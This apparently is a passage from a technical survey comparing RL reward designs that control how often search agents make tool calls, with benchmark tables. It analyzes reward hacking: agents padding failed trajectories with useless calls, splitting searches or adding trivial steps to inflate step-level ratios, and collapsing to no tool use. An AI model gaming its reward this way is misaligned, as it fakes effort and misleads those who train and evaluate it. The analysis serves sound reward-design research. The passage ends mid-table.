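The figures for the 27-billion-parameter model come from a checkpoint partway through training, because the finished model had almost stopped using tools. After step 300, its calls fell to 0.01 per trajectory. A longer run of 1,000 steps ended the same way, and success on the training tasks fell too. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models kept using tools.

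It's unclear why only the largest model did. A larger model can answer more questions from memory, so more of its groups will contain a correct trajectory without any calls, and OTC-PO discourages calls most in those groups. The learning rate was also higher at this size, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the model Ye and colleagues trained with their own method at the same rate kept making calls. Their rerun also may not exactly match the original, because they describe n as the minimum within a group, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the lowest value seen in training.

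An agent that has stopped searching can't easily relearn to search. If no trajectory in a GRPO group contains a search, the group provides no evidence that searching would have done better, and the update can only favor some guesses over others. Multiplying by correctness therefore doesn't rule out collapse, because the agent no longer tries searching, even though a useful search would still be rewarded.

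Agents can also stop searching too early without collapsing. The 4-billion-parameter OTC-PO model kept its success rate on GAIA, but on HotpotQA it fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77 per question. On MuSiQue, which has longer chains of facts, success fell from 21.4% to 15.6% and calls from 6.22 to 1.11. Even the 9-billion-parameter model dropped from 75.8% to 70.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Much of what the untrained models did on GAIA was unnecessary, but a two-hop question leaves less to cut. At 0.77 calls per question, the agent must have answered many HotpotQA questions from memory or after looking up only one of the two facts.

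### When a right answer gets a negative advantage

Fang and Sun attribute the instability of such penalties to what they call sign reversal. As described earlier, when every answer in a GRPO group is right, an answer with more calls than average gets a negative advantage, which can be large.

AdaTIR limits the penalty in two ways. It applies only to right answers, and only on questions that the group gets right more than 20% of the time. For N calls out of a limit N_max, the penalty is

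λ × sin(π/2 × N / N_max),

where λ sets its size. With a limit of four calls, the first costs 0.38λ and the fourth only 0.08λ, so the penalty bears mostly on whether to use a tool at all.

AdaTIR also standardizes correctness and efficiency separately, then limits how far efficiency can move the total:

advantage = correctness advantage + β × clipped efficiency advantage.

The clipping keeps the efficiency advantage within ±(δ × |correctness advantage| + η), where η is a positive constant for right answers and zero for wrong ones. Fang and Sun set β to 0.9 and δ to 0.99. In the earlier example with 15 of 16 answers right, a right answer had a correctness advantage of +0.26 and an efficiency advantage of −1.34. Without clipping, the weighted total is −0.95. With clipping, it is about +0.03, ignoring η, so the update no longer discourages the right answer. If all 16 answers are right, the efficiency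 term can be at most 0.9 × η in either direction.

In a test on mathematics problems, training without the clipping broke down near step 1,100, when the gradients exploded:

| Training | AIME 2024: accuracy | AIME 2024: calls | AIME 2025: accuracy | AIME 2025: calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 26.7% | 0.90 | 26.7% | 0.97 |
| Penalty without clipping | 30.0% | 0.33 | 20.0% | 0.27 |
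| Penalty with clipping | 33.3% | 0.50 | 26.7% | 0.70 |

Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so these accuracies differ by one or two problems and are weak evidence about which reward is best. The exploding gradients are stronger evidence that the clipping matters.

The same problem affects AdaTIR's comparison with OTC-PO, which also involves code tools rather than search. On AIME 2024, OTC-PO scored 20.0% with 1.1 calls, one problem fewer than its correctness-only control, which scored 23.3% with 2.2 calls. AdaTIR scored 33.3% with 0.5 calls, but Fang and Sun allowed one call per problem and took the OTC-PO figures from runs that allowed three. Their own control also did better under the one-call limit, at 26.7%.

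Fang and Sun also ran a small test on search. A 3-billion-parameter model trained as in Search-R1 averaged 0.300 over seven question sets, with 1.00 searches per question. With AdaTIR, it averaged 0.313 with 0.95 searches. The control already searched only once per question, so there was little room to reduce searches. They took both results from step 200 because they expected longer runs to collapse. The test therefore can't show whether the clipping prevents call collapse in a search agent.

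### Correct answers per call

Wang and colleagues measure efficiency by tool productivity:

tool productivity = number of correct answers / total number of calls.

By this measure, OTC-PO improved the 7-billion-parameter PPO model on Natural Questions by 215%. But the ratio of correct answers to calls grows without limit as calls approach zero, even if accuracy falls. In the running example, an agent that always searches once gets 0.50 correct answers per call, and one that always searches four times gets 0.16. An agent that searches once on one question in a hundred and guesses on the rest gets about 30 correct answers per call, but its accuracy is 30%.

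The ratio goes wrong because it credits calls with answers that didn't need them. An agent that is right 30% of the time from memory gets those answers for free, and dividing them by a handful of calls makes the calls look extremely productive. A better question is how much accuracy the agent loses for each call it saves:

| OTC-PO result | Calls saved per question | Accuracy lost (points) | Points lost per call saved | Change in tool productivity |
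|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PPO, Natural Questions | 2.24 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +215% |
| 3B, PPO, Natural Questions | 0.73 | 4.8 | 6.6 | +51% |
| 4B, rerun, MuSiQue | 5.11 | 5.8 | 1.1 | +308% |
| 4B, rerun, HotpotQA | 2.12 | 14.6 | 6.9 | +154% |

Tool productivity rose in every row, including the last, where the agent lost about a third of its right answers. The points lost per call saved can be compared with the break-even rule. Saving calls is worthwhile for the 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA only if avoiding one search is worth more than 0.069 of a right answer, while for the 7-billion-parameter model on Natural Questions it is worthwhile for almost any value placed on avoiding a search.

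Very few calls can also be the right number. With AdaTIR, a 7-billion-parameter model made 0.02 code calls per problem on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and its accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. The collapsed 27-billion-parameter model made about as few calls, so a designer can't tell efficiency from collapse by the call count alone and has to check accuracy too, preferably on questions that the model can't answer from memory.

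Ye and colleagues use a different measure, which multiplies the success rate by the unused share of the call limit:

success rate × (1 − average calls / call limit).

An agent that never succeeds scores 0 however few calls it makes, and the score can't exceed the success rate. Saving one call is worth about as much as the success rate divided by the number of calls left unused. With a 20-call limit, an agent with 39.8% success and 3.42 calls could give up about 2.4 points of success to save one call and keep the same score. On MuSiQue, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 0.147 both before and after OTC-PO training, because saving five calls makes up for losing more than a quarter of its right answers. With a higher call limit, each saved call would count for less, and the untrained model would score higher than the trained one.

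## Penalizing only the searches that are not needed

A flat penalty lowers the reward as much for the second search in the perfume trajectory, which found Britney Spears's birthplace, as for the third, which only confirmed where McComb is. To penalize only the third, the training software has to identify which searches the agent needed. Some designers estimate how many searches the whole question needs and penalize only those beyond the estimate. Others judge each search separately, usually with a second language model.

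### Trying each question without search

*SAAS* proposes a training method, also called SAAS, in which the agent attempts every question eight times, four times with its search tool disabled and four times with it enabled. The results put the question into one of three classes:

| Result of the eight attempts | Class | Charge for a right answer with N searches |
|---|---|---|
| At least two right answers without search | No search needed | 0.05 × N |
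| No right answer without search, at least one with it | Search needed | 0.05 × (N − N_min) |
| Anything else | Undetermined | None |

N_min is the fewest searches used in any correct attempt among the four with search enabled. The agent's reward is its answer's F1 score, and the penalty applies only when that score is 1.

Suppose every attempt to answer the perfume question without search fails, and one attempt succeeds after two searches. The two-search trajectory then earns 1.00 and the three-search trajectory earns 0.95. If two attempts without search had been right, the three-search trajectory would earn 0.85. N_min covers only the current attempts, unlike OTC-PO's record, so a lucky guess can't lower it for the rest of training.

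Four attempts give only a rough estimate of what the model knows. In the earlier invented example, the agent is right 30% of the time when it guesses and 65% of the time after four searches. Four guesses include at least two right ones about 35% of the time, so SAAS would often class such a question as needing no search. This mistake does little harm on average, because the agent then faces the gated penalty of 0.05 from the earlier table, and three searches still have the highest expected reward under that penalty.

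The software also standardizes rewards separately for the attempts with and without search. If all four attempts with search are right and use one search each, they get the same reward, so the penalty has no effect. The agent can learn to skip the search only if it already skips it in some attempts.

SAAS does not penalize searches until accuracy stops improving. In one run on a 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of searches per question fell from about 2.0 to below 1.0 when the penalty started. F1 dipped slightly and then held steady, without the collapse that a fixed penalty had caused.

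### What SAAS saves

*SAAS* compares its agents with a correctness-only control and with agents trained on a step-level reward that Wu, Zhang and colleagues proposed in *HiPRAG* (2025). The figures are averages over seven question sets, with GPT-4 judging the answers:

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | Correctness only | 46.5% | 2.26 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | HiPRAG | 43.6% | 1.89 |
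| Qwen2.5, 3B | SAAS | 45.8% | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Correctness only | 50.2% | 2.94 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 |
| Qwen3, 4B | Correctness only | 53.6% | 2.21 |
| Qwen3, 4B | SAAS | 52.8% | 1.25 |

At 7 billion parameters, SAAS scored 1.5 points lower than the control but made almost two fewer searches per question, a loss of about 0.8 points per search saved. That loss is worth accepting unless searches are very cheap. The SAAS agent also searched on only 45.9% of the questions it could answer from memory, while the control searched on all of them.

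Accuracy fell mostly on questions that need several facts. On HotpotQA, it fell from 57.6% to 53.6% as searches fell from 3.02 to 0.96, and on 2WikiMultiHopQA it fell from 49.2% to 45.9% as searches fell from 3.86 to 1.18. An agent that averages about one search on two-hop questions must be skipping some searches it needs. On the three sets of mostly single-fact questions, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points.

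HiPRAG's lead of 1.1 points at this size comes entirely from Natural Questions, where it scored 56.0% and SAAS 47.8%. The control scored 48.3% there, so the search penalty can't explain the gap. Averaged over the other six sets, SAAS was very slightly ahead.

The ablations, all on the 3-billion-parameter model, are harder to interpret. Applying the penalty from the start of training lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, as described earlier. Classifying the questions only once, with the untrained model, gave 42.8% accuracy and 1.07 searches. *SAAS* attributes this result to the agent's growing knowledge, which makes the old classes wrong. But the old classes should mostly miss questions that the agent has since learned to answer, which would lead to more searches, and the number of searches fell slightly.

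Another test varied how many correct answers without search a question needed to be classed as "no search needed". Accuracy was 43.1% with a threshold of one, 45.8% with two, 43.7% with three and 43.0% with four. A threshold of one penalizes searches on too many questions, so its lower accuracy makes sense. Thresholds of three and four penalize searches on fewer questions than a threshold of two, so accuracy should have moved closer to the control's 46.5%, but it fell. Variation between training runs may well account for differences of two or three points. If so, the result for fixed classes is also uncertain.

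### A budget for each task, set before training

Before training begins, CARE-PO, the method of Ye and colleagues, estimates how many calls each task needs. Each training task comes with a recorded trajectory that succeeded, usually a wasteful one. A judge model reduces it to the essential steps, and the number of steps left is the task's reference budget. The judge also lists the facts that those steps had to find, and a second prompt checks that the budget is achievable. Because the budget never changes, a lucky run can't make the target stricter, as it can with OTC-PO.

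The reward multiplies two factors:

reward = value of the result × (1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ × (1 − u))),

where u is the cost of the trajectory, measured in budgets:

u = charged calls / budget + (1 − coverage).

Coverage is the share of the listed facts that appear in the tool results. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is steepest at zero, so the second factor stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and changes fastest when the agent has spent exactly one budget. The constant γ sets how steep the curve is. (Ye and colleagues train one model with several values of γ, so that a user can ask for low or high effort in the prompt.)

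A right answer has a value of 1. With γ = 1 and all the evidence found, it earns the following under two budgets that Ye and colleagues use as an illustration:

| Calls | Reward with a budget of 3 | Reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 1.27 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

The fourth call lowers the reward for a right answer by 0.16 on the task with a budget of 3 and by about 0.03 on the one with a budget of 10. Leaving aside partial credit for wrong answers, the agent should make that call on the smaller task only if it multiplies the chance of a right answer by at least 1.19, compared with 1.03 on the larger task. After ten calls on the smaller task, another call lowers the reward by almost nothing, so the reward is nearly the same for a trajectory three times over budget as for one six times over.

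The penalty for missing evidence reduces the reward for guessing. Without it, a correct guess with no calls would have a cost of 0 and a reward of 1.38. With it, the guess has a cost of 1 and a reward of 1.00, the same as a correct answer that used the full budget and found all the evidence.

It also penalizes useful calls less than useless ones. Suppose the budget is 3 and the checklist has two facts. A call that finds one of them adds 1/3 to the penalty and removes 1/2, so the total falls. A call that finds neither adds 1/3. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice and adds 2/3. The three searches in the failed magazine trajectory would not count twice, because they were worded slightly differently.

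Wrong answers can earn partial credit, equal to the coverage times a constant of at most 0.30. A wrong answer can therefore earn at most 0.30 × 1.5 = 0.45, which is below the 0.50 minimum for a right answer. A wrong answer without any calls earns 0.

### A successful example in every group

Ye and colleagues also add the recorded successful trajectory to each group of eight attempts. If all eight attempts answer wrongly without a single call, they all earn 0, and the agent would normally learn nothing from the group. With the recorded trajectory included, each failed attempt gets an advantage of about −0.35 and the recorded one gets +2.83, which makes searching more likely again.

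If the agent's own attempts do well, the recorded trajectory usually scores below average because it used too many calls. The software then sets the trajectory's advantage to zero instead of a negative value, so the trajectory has no direct effect on the update.

Agents of all three sizes kept searching. In the last fifth of training, at most 2.2% of attempts had no calls, whereas OTC-PO's largest model stopped making calls altogether. Ye and colleagues did not train a version without the recorded trajectory, so it's unclear whether that trajectory, the fixed budget or the evidence charge kept the agents searching.

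Removing the penalty for missing evidence barely changed the 9-billion-parameter agent's success rate on GAIA (39.6% without it, 39.8% with it) but raised the number of calls per question from 3.42 to 4.00. This is odd, because one would expect such a penalty to increase the number of calls. The difference in calls came entirely from trajectories with wrong answers, so in this test the penalty mainly shortened failed trajectories.

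### CARE-PO's results

On GAIA, the trained models usually succeeded more often with fewer calls:

| Model | Setting | Success | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Untrained | 27.5% | 8.27 |
| 4B | Low effort | 31.9% | 5.01 |
| 4B | High effort | 31.9% | 7.60 |
| 9B | Untrained | 40.2% | 8.26 |
| 9B | Low effort | 39.8% | 3.42 |
| 9B | High effort | 43.8% | 4.44 |
| 27B | Untrained | 51.3% | 10.66 |
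| 27B | Low effort | 57.4% | 5.20 |
| 27B | High effort | 54.7% | 6.12 |

At 9 billion parameters, much of the reduction in calls came from trajectories that had been reaching the 20-call limit. The share of trajectories that reached it fell from 15.6% to 1.4% at low effort and 3.4% at high effort. The calls in those trajectories account for 58.5% of the reduction at low effort, and cutting them short did little harm to accuracy because almost all of them had ended in wrong answers. Calls also fell by 57.5% on easier questions, the 37 that both the untrained and the low-effort agent answered correctly in every run.

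The penalty removed some necessary calls along with the unneeded ones. The judge model classified 58% of the calls removed at low effort as repeats, 20% as bringing no new information, and 21% as necessary.

The agent learned to make more calls on tasks that needed more. Late in training, successful attempts by the 27-billion-parameter model averaged 2.57 calls on tasks with a budget of 3 and 3.54 on tasks with a budget of 5. Early in training, the number of calls did not rise with the budget.

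The 9-billion-parameter model did worse on multi-hop questions. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, its success rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort, compared with 70.6% under OTC-PO. Its success rate also fell on the other three multi-hop sets. Neither the larger nor the smaller model showed a significant loss on these questions at either setting.

The training tasks may have contributed. Ye and colleagues kept only tasks whose recorded trajectory used at least twice the budget, because the others left little to cut. A model trained only on tasks with a lot of waste may learn to cut calls even on questions with little waste. It's unclear why this would hurt only the middle-sized model, though that model also cut its calls the most, making 23% as many at low effort as before training.

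### Tracing the evidence back from the answer

A budget applies to the whole task, so it doesn't separate wasted calls from useful ones. *CRISP* (Mo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) labels each step by whether it contributed evidence for the final answer. A large teacher model works backward from the answer and marks a step as critical if the step found necessary evidence, or a link to it, that later critical steps don't already provide.

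This takes one call to the teacher for every step, which is too slow for training. Mo and colleagues therefore trained a 9-billion-parameter model, the recognizer, to label a whole trajectory at once. If it finds K critical steps and T redundant ones, a right answer earns

reward = 1 + 0.1 × K / (K + α × T),

and a wrong answer earns 0. The constant α sets how much a redundant step counts, and the main experiments use 0.7.

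If the recognizer marks the third search in the perfume trajectory as redundant, K is 2 and T is 1. The ratio is 2 / 2.7 = 0.74, so the trajectory's reward is 1.074. Without that search, it would be 1.100. The difference is small, but standardization enlarges it when every answer in a GRPO group is right, as it does with small search penalties.

Because the reward depends on a ratio, a redundant step lowers the reward less in a longer trajectory. With ten critical steps, one redundant step lowers the ratio only to 0.93. The agent could also raise the ratio by splitting a useful search into two that each find part of the evidence. Mo and colleagues do not report this behavior.

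They compared CRISP with a correctness-only control and with OTC-PO's reward, all trained from the same model:

| Reward | BrowseComp: accuracy | BrowseComp: turns | HLE-Verified: accuracy | HLE-Verified: turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 36.22% | 30.95 | 33.02% | 9.86 |
| OTC-PO | 29.40% | 21.15 | 31.87% | 4.55 |
| CRISP | 35.69% | 26.28 | 33.41% | 6.58 |

On BrowseComp, CRISP lost 0.1 points for each turn it saved, while OTC-PO lost 0.7 points per turn. This supports judging steps individually on long tasks, where penalizing every call is most likely to remove something the agent needs. On HLE-Verified, a corrected version of Humanity's Last Exam, OTC-PO saved 5.3 turns and CRISP saved 3.3, but OTC-PO scored about one point below the control, so the better choice there is less clear.

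On BrowseComp, CRISP's agent ran 5.5 fewer searches per question than the control and opened 0.8 more pages, which suggests that it replaced some repeated searching with reading. When Mo and colleagues removed the efficiency term and trained the agent further on HLE-Verified, it still averaged 6.43 turns, compared with 10.18 for the control, and was about as accurate.

They also tested three values of α on HLE-Verified:

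| α | Turns | Accuracy | Questions without a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.18 | 31.49% | 14.25% |
| 0.7 | 6.58 | 33.41% | 12.10% |
| 1.0 | 6.21 | 32.18% | 11.49% |

Mo and colleagues conclude that 0.5 removes too little waste and 1.0 begins to remove useful steps. The effect on the number of turns is clear, but the accuracy differences are too small to establish that 0.7 is best. The test set has only about 440 questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about two points.

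### Checking for missing searches as well

The HiPRAG reward covers both unnecessary and missed searches. The agent writes its reasoning as separate steps, some with a search and some without. To check a search step, the software gives the agent's query to the same model as a standalone question, without search. If a judge model finds the answer equivalent to what the agent concluded from the search, the search counts as unnecessary. For a step without a search, another judge checks whether the reasoning and conclusion are correct. If they aren't, the step counts as a missed search.

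A right answer in the correct format then earns

reward = 1 + 0.4 × (good steps / all steps).

If only the third search in the perfume trajectory fails the check, two of three steps are good and the reward is 1.27. Without that search, the reward would be 1.40. But a model that knows where Britney Spears was born could also answer the second query from memory, so only the first search, which identifies the singer, would be necessary.

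An agent could also inflate this ratio by adding steps without a search, because those steps count toward it. For example, an agent with two good steps and one bad one could raise its share of good steps from 67% to 83% by adding three correct but trivial statements. Wu and colleagues do not report that agents did this.

They tested each half of the reward separately on a 3-billion-parameter model, counting an answer as right if it contained the reference:

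| Steps that the reward judges | Accuracy | Searches judged unnecessary | Steps without search judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Only steps with a search | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Only steps without a search | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from penalizing missed searches. Penalizing only unnecessary searches made the agent slightly less accurate and more likely to make mistakes when it didn't search. Even a selective penalty can therefore make an agent search too little, unless the reward also encourages it to search when needed. The agent trained with the full reward still searched less than Search-R1, with 1.75 searches per question compared to 2.45.

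The choice of 0.4 as the weight also affected accuracy, which was 59.6% with a weight of 0.2 and 62.5% with 0.6. Wu and colleagues suggest that a large weight favors short, cautious trajectories and discourages steps that might correct a mistake.

HiPRAG's best-known result is a fall in the over-search rate from 27% to 2.3%, but the two figures come from different tests. The 27% is Search-R1's rate in *Search Wisely*, where the model could also use the preceding text. In HiPRAG's own test, the 7-billion-parameter control model rewarded only for correctness had a rate of 5.2%, so the new reward reduced over-searching by a little more than half.

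*SAAS* reports very different results for its own HiPRAG agent. That agent searched on 100% of the questions it could have answered from memory, and 19.5% of its searches came after it had enough evidence. Over-search rates from different papers are not comparable, because testing whether the model can answer a query is different from testing whether it can answer the whole question.

### Penalizing similar queries

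Some designers look only for repetition, which is easier to detect than lack of need. Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, compare the words in each pair of queries by Jaccard similarity:

similarity = words in both queries / words in either query.

They average this over all pairs in the trajectory and subtract 0.1 times the average from the reward. The penalty applies to both right and wrong answers. It can't exceed 0.1, so a right answer always gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

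Counting shared words penalizes useful corrections as well as pointless repeats. DeepDiver's agent found the racing driver Daniil Kvyat after changing "No.26 car F1 endurance racing" to "No.26 car F1 drivers". Three of the six distinct words appear in both queries, for a similarity of 0.5, so if these were the only two queries, the penalty would be 0.05. The agent would still gain from the second query if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points.

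The average also gives the agent an incentive to add unrelated queries. Suppose two queries have a similarity of 0.25, and the agent adds a third with no words in common with either. The average falls from 0.25 to 0.083 and the penalty from 0.025 to 0.008, even if the third query was useless. This rule would probably not penalize the needless search in the perfume trajectory, since it was about a new subject.

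In tests on 266 BrowseComp questions, the penalty reduced tool calls by about 14%. Lu and colleagues also report that accuracy late in training was about 20% higher. This must be a relative gain, because their agent answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly. The gain amounts to roughly five more correct answers. Their 32-billion-parameter agent still searched more than it needed to, which they attribute to training mainly on difficult questions.

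### When judging steps leads to more searching

Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, use a judge model to detect repetition, but their reward makes the agent search more. Under a correctness-only reward, they had found that agents could end up repeating the same tool call without becoming more accurate. In their alternative, GPT-4.1 labels every search as new or redundant. It also labels every page reading, and allows one extra source for checking each fact. A right answer in the correct format earns

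reward = 0.1 + the larger of 0.5 and (1 − share of redundant calls),

and a wrong one earns

reward = 0.1 + 0.2 × min(1, D_search / 8) + 0.2 × min(1, D_page / 16),

where D_search is the number of new searches minus redundant ones, and D_page is the same for page readings. A wrong answer can therefore earn up to 0.5, still less than the 0.6 that a right answer earns at minimum.

In the failed magazine trajectory, the judge would probably label the first search new and the other two redundant. D_search is then −1 and the trajectory earns 0.075. With three different queries, it would earn 0.175, even with the same wrong answer. This difference encourages the agent to try something else when it's stuck, as it needed to do in that trajectory. It also rewards any query that looks new, sensible or not.

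The reward for right answers has a similar problem. One redundant call out of three reduces the reward to 0.77, but one out of ten reduces it only to 1.00. Seven more calls can therefore raise the reward without finding anything useful, as long as the judge labels them new.

Singh and colleagues first trained a 4-billion-parameter agent on correctness and format, then continued with either the same reward or the new one:

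| Reward in the second stage | SimpleQA | FRAMES | WebWalker | Seal0 | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness and format | 88.2% | 58.2% | 43.2% | 21.6% | 5,500 |
| Step-level reward | 90.0% | 64.8% | 50.0% | 22.5% | 14,500 |

With this reward, the agent gained 6.8 points on WebWalker but used more than two and a half times as many tokens. It gained only 1.8 points on SimpleQA, whose questions need few searches. A designer who wants an agent to search longer without repeating itself might accept the extra tokens.

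These rewards treat the report's two running examples quite differently:

| Reward | Cost of the needless third search in the perfume trajectory | Cost of the two repeated searches in the failed magazine trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| SAAS | 0.05, if another right attempt used two searches | None |
| CARE-PO, γ = 1 | 0.23, with a budget of two calls | None, if it found no listed evidence |
| CRISP | 0.026, if the recognizer marks it redundant | None |
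| HiPRAG | 0.13, if the model can answer that query from memory | None |
| DeepDive | None, if it shares no words with the others | 0.08, if the queries are 80% similar |
| Fathom-DeepResearch | None, if the judge considers it new | 0.05 |

The rewards have different scales, so the amounts are only roughly comparable. A reward that penalizes searches only when the answer is right can't directly discourage an agent from repeating a failed query. A test for similar wording misses searches that are new but unnecessary.

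### What the extra information costs

SAAS classifies its questions without a judge, but it runs half of its attempts without search. Those attempts take little compute and also train the model to answer from memory. But they leave only four attempts in which the agent can practice searching, so N_min comes from the best of very few trajectories.

Most of the work in CARE-PO is preparing tasks before training. Of about 64,000 candidate tasks, only 1,825 passed all of Ye and colleagues' checks, and they trained on 300. The method also needs a recorded success for every task, which rules out tasks that no available agent can do.

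Step-level methods need a judge throughout training. HiPRAG checks every step of every trajectory with the commercial models GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini. CRISP's recognizer reads each successful trajectory only once, but Mo and colleagues first had to train it on the teacher's labels. Their experiments ran on 64 H800 processors.

The judge can also be wrong. Mo and colleagues tested their recognizer on questions with known evidence documents. They found that 98.5% of the steps it marked as critical contained at least one of those documents, and that the marked steps covered all of them in 85.6% of trajectories. This is good evidence that the marked steps are useful, but it doesn't show that the other steps are useless, because a search can help without returning one of the listed documents.

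CRISP instructs the teacher to mark a step as not critical if it only rules out a wrong option, but such searches can be useful. An agent looking for a racing driver might have to eliminate several candidates before finding the right one, and CRISP would count those searches as waste. A judge's occasional random mistakes should mostly average out over many trajectories, but a consistent mistake like this one is worse because training can teach the agent to skip a whole category of useful searches.

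Mo and colleagues also checked whether the labels matter to the agent. They took 100 trajectories from the correctness-only control, removed the answers, and let the agent continue from part of the record. It got 33% right with only the critical steps, 27% with only the redundant ones, and 35% with everything. With only the critical steps, it also finished in 8.1 turns instead of 11.1. The six-question difference between critical and redundant steps is small, but the drop in turns also suggests that the critical steps hold most of what the agent needs.

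All of these methods also require checking whether the final answer is right. SAAS uses correctness to sort questions, CRISP and HiPRAG use it to decide when to give the bonus, and CARE-PO uses it to choose its recorded trajectories. A long research report has no single right answer to check. Fathom-DeepResearch uses a separate model to write reports, which Singh and colleagues trained to imitate 2,500 examples written by GPT-5, without using the step-level reward.

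A grader could score a report by the required facts it contains, as in *KARL*'s biomedical task, and CARE-PO's evidence checklist already works similarly. But someone has to write the list, and useful findings that aren't on it get no credit. Judging the steps would be even harder. CRISP counts a search as needed if it supports the final answer, and in a report almost any search can support some sentence. An agent could make a pointless search look necessary by adding a sentence about what it found.

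## Rewards with a target range for the number of searches

A designer can choose a reasonable number of searches in advance and lower the reward for doing more or fewer, without judging which searches the agent needed. This is meant to prevent both searching too little and searching too much. When Yan and colleagues tried a reward that only penalized tool calls, their agent became "tool-shy" and searched too little on hard questions. With a dense reward for the search process, the agent searched on nearly every question, whether or not that helped.

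### A lower target for right answers than for wrong ones

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DR-MMSearchAgent*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images using image and text searches. They wanted it to search more persistently than MMSearch-R1, which tended to settle on two tool calls. Their reward is

reward = 0.7 × correctness + 0.2 × format + 0.1 × count score,

where the count score follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve:

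count score = exp(−(N − μ)² / (2σ²)).

The score is 1 when the number of tool calls, N, equals the target, μ, and falls toward 0 on both sides, with σ setting the width of the curve. μ is higher and σ smaller for wrong answers than for right ones, because Wang, Yan and colleagues assume that an agent that answers wrongly failed for lack of evidence.

They list only one pair of values for each training run: a mean of 4 and a width of 1.2 for the best run, and a mean of 3 with the same width for another. They don't give separate values for right and wrong answers. As an illustration, suppose the target is 3 for right answers and 4 for wrong ones, with a width of 1.2 for both (the width for right answers should really be larger). A trajectory in the correct format then earns:

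| Tool calls | Count score if right | Reward if right | Count score if wrong | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.04 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.71 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.971 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.04 | 0.904 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

The agent doesn't know which target will apply while it is searching. Under these values, four calls have a higher expected count score than three whenever the chance of a correct answer is below 50%. The reward therefore favors more searching on hard questions, even though nobody has labeled them as hard.

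The target can also reward a search that the agent didn't need. In an example from the paper, the agent had to say where the latest festival of traditional Hina dolls took place. It found the answer, Tokyo, with an image search and a text search. A third search added the date but didn't change the place. With a target of 3, that search raises the reward from 0.971 to 1.000. The needless third search in the perfume trajectory would raise the reward by the same amount.

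### Padding a failed trajectory

A failed trajectory can earn a higher reward by making useless calls. In the table, a wrong answer earns 0.204 after one call and 0.300 after four, whatever the calls contain. The failed magazine trajectory would earn 0.271 for its three near-identical searches, and a fourth would raise that to 0.300. Calls beyond the fourth lower the reward. A wrong answer with extra calls never earns more than a right answer, which earns at least 0.90 in the correct format.

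However, padding can earn about as much as a long search that has a small chance of success. In the earlier example, the question takes ten searches, after which the agent has a 15% chance of answering correctly. Running all ten earns 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.305 on average, barely more than the 0.300 for a wrong answer after four. If the chance were 14%, giving up after four would earn more.

As with small search penalties, GRPO can make this incentive to pad failed attempts much stronger. Suppose all eight attempts at a question are wrong, and four make one call while the other four make four calls. The attempts with one call then get an advantage of −1, and those with four calls get +1. The count score's weight of 0.1 does little to prevent this because it almost cancels in such a group, as *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows for extra rewards in general. Multiplying the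 count score by correctness would remove the incentive, as it does for LexiHorizon's capped bonus.

Wang, Yan and colleagues mention a scaling factor meant to prevent reward hacking, but they don't give its value or its place in the formula. If it halved the count score of wrong answers, padding a wrong answer from one call to four would gain 0.048 instead of 0.096. In a group with four right answers after three calls, two wrong ones after one call and two wrong ones after four, the factor would reduce the difference in advantage between the two kinds of wrong answer from 0.26 to 0.12. In the all-wrong group, the factor cancels too, so it would help only on questions that the agent sometimes gets right.

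The method also multiplies each advantage by a number between 1 and 2 that depends on where responses end. The 5% of trajectories with the lowest rewards get the largest multiplier in the batch. Among well-formatted wrong answers, those farthest from the target get the lowest rewards, so this step could discourage wrong answers given after few searches even more strongly than those padded with extra searches.

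### What the count score changed

Wang, Yan and colleagues tested the count score by adding it to two versions of their training recipe. Accuracy on FVQA-test, a set of questions about images, rose from 59.7% to 60.8% without the length-based multiplier and from 63.4% to 64.9% with it. These comparisons isolate the count score, but gains this small could easily come from variation between training runs.

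They also varied the target:

| Mean and width | Accuracy | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1.2 | 65.2% | 7 |
| 4 and 1.2 | 66.8% | 9 |
| 0 and 0 | 63.4% | 10 |

A width of zero has no meaning in the formula, so the last row is presumably a run without the count score. Its accuracy matches that of a run in the first test that lacked both the count score and the component that condenses search results. If they are the same run, the 3.4-point gap to the best agent reflects the removal of both.

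The turn counts may be more informative. If a call and its result count as separate turns, three calls and an answer make seven turns, and four calls and an answer make nine. In that case, the agents learned to hit their targets almost exactly, so the designer decided how much they searched. If each turn instead contains one call, both agents overshot their targets so far that the count score was close to zero and probably had little influence by the end of training.

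### A wide flat range, as in SearchArt

*SearchArt* (2026), from Huawei Cloud, describes a 27-billion-parameter agent for much longer tasks, with a limit of 100 turns. Its reward is the sum of a correctness score, a weighted format score and a weighted turn score. With x as the share of the turn budget used, the turn score is:

| Turns used | Turn score | Example |
|---|---|---|
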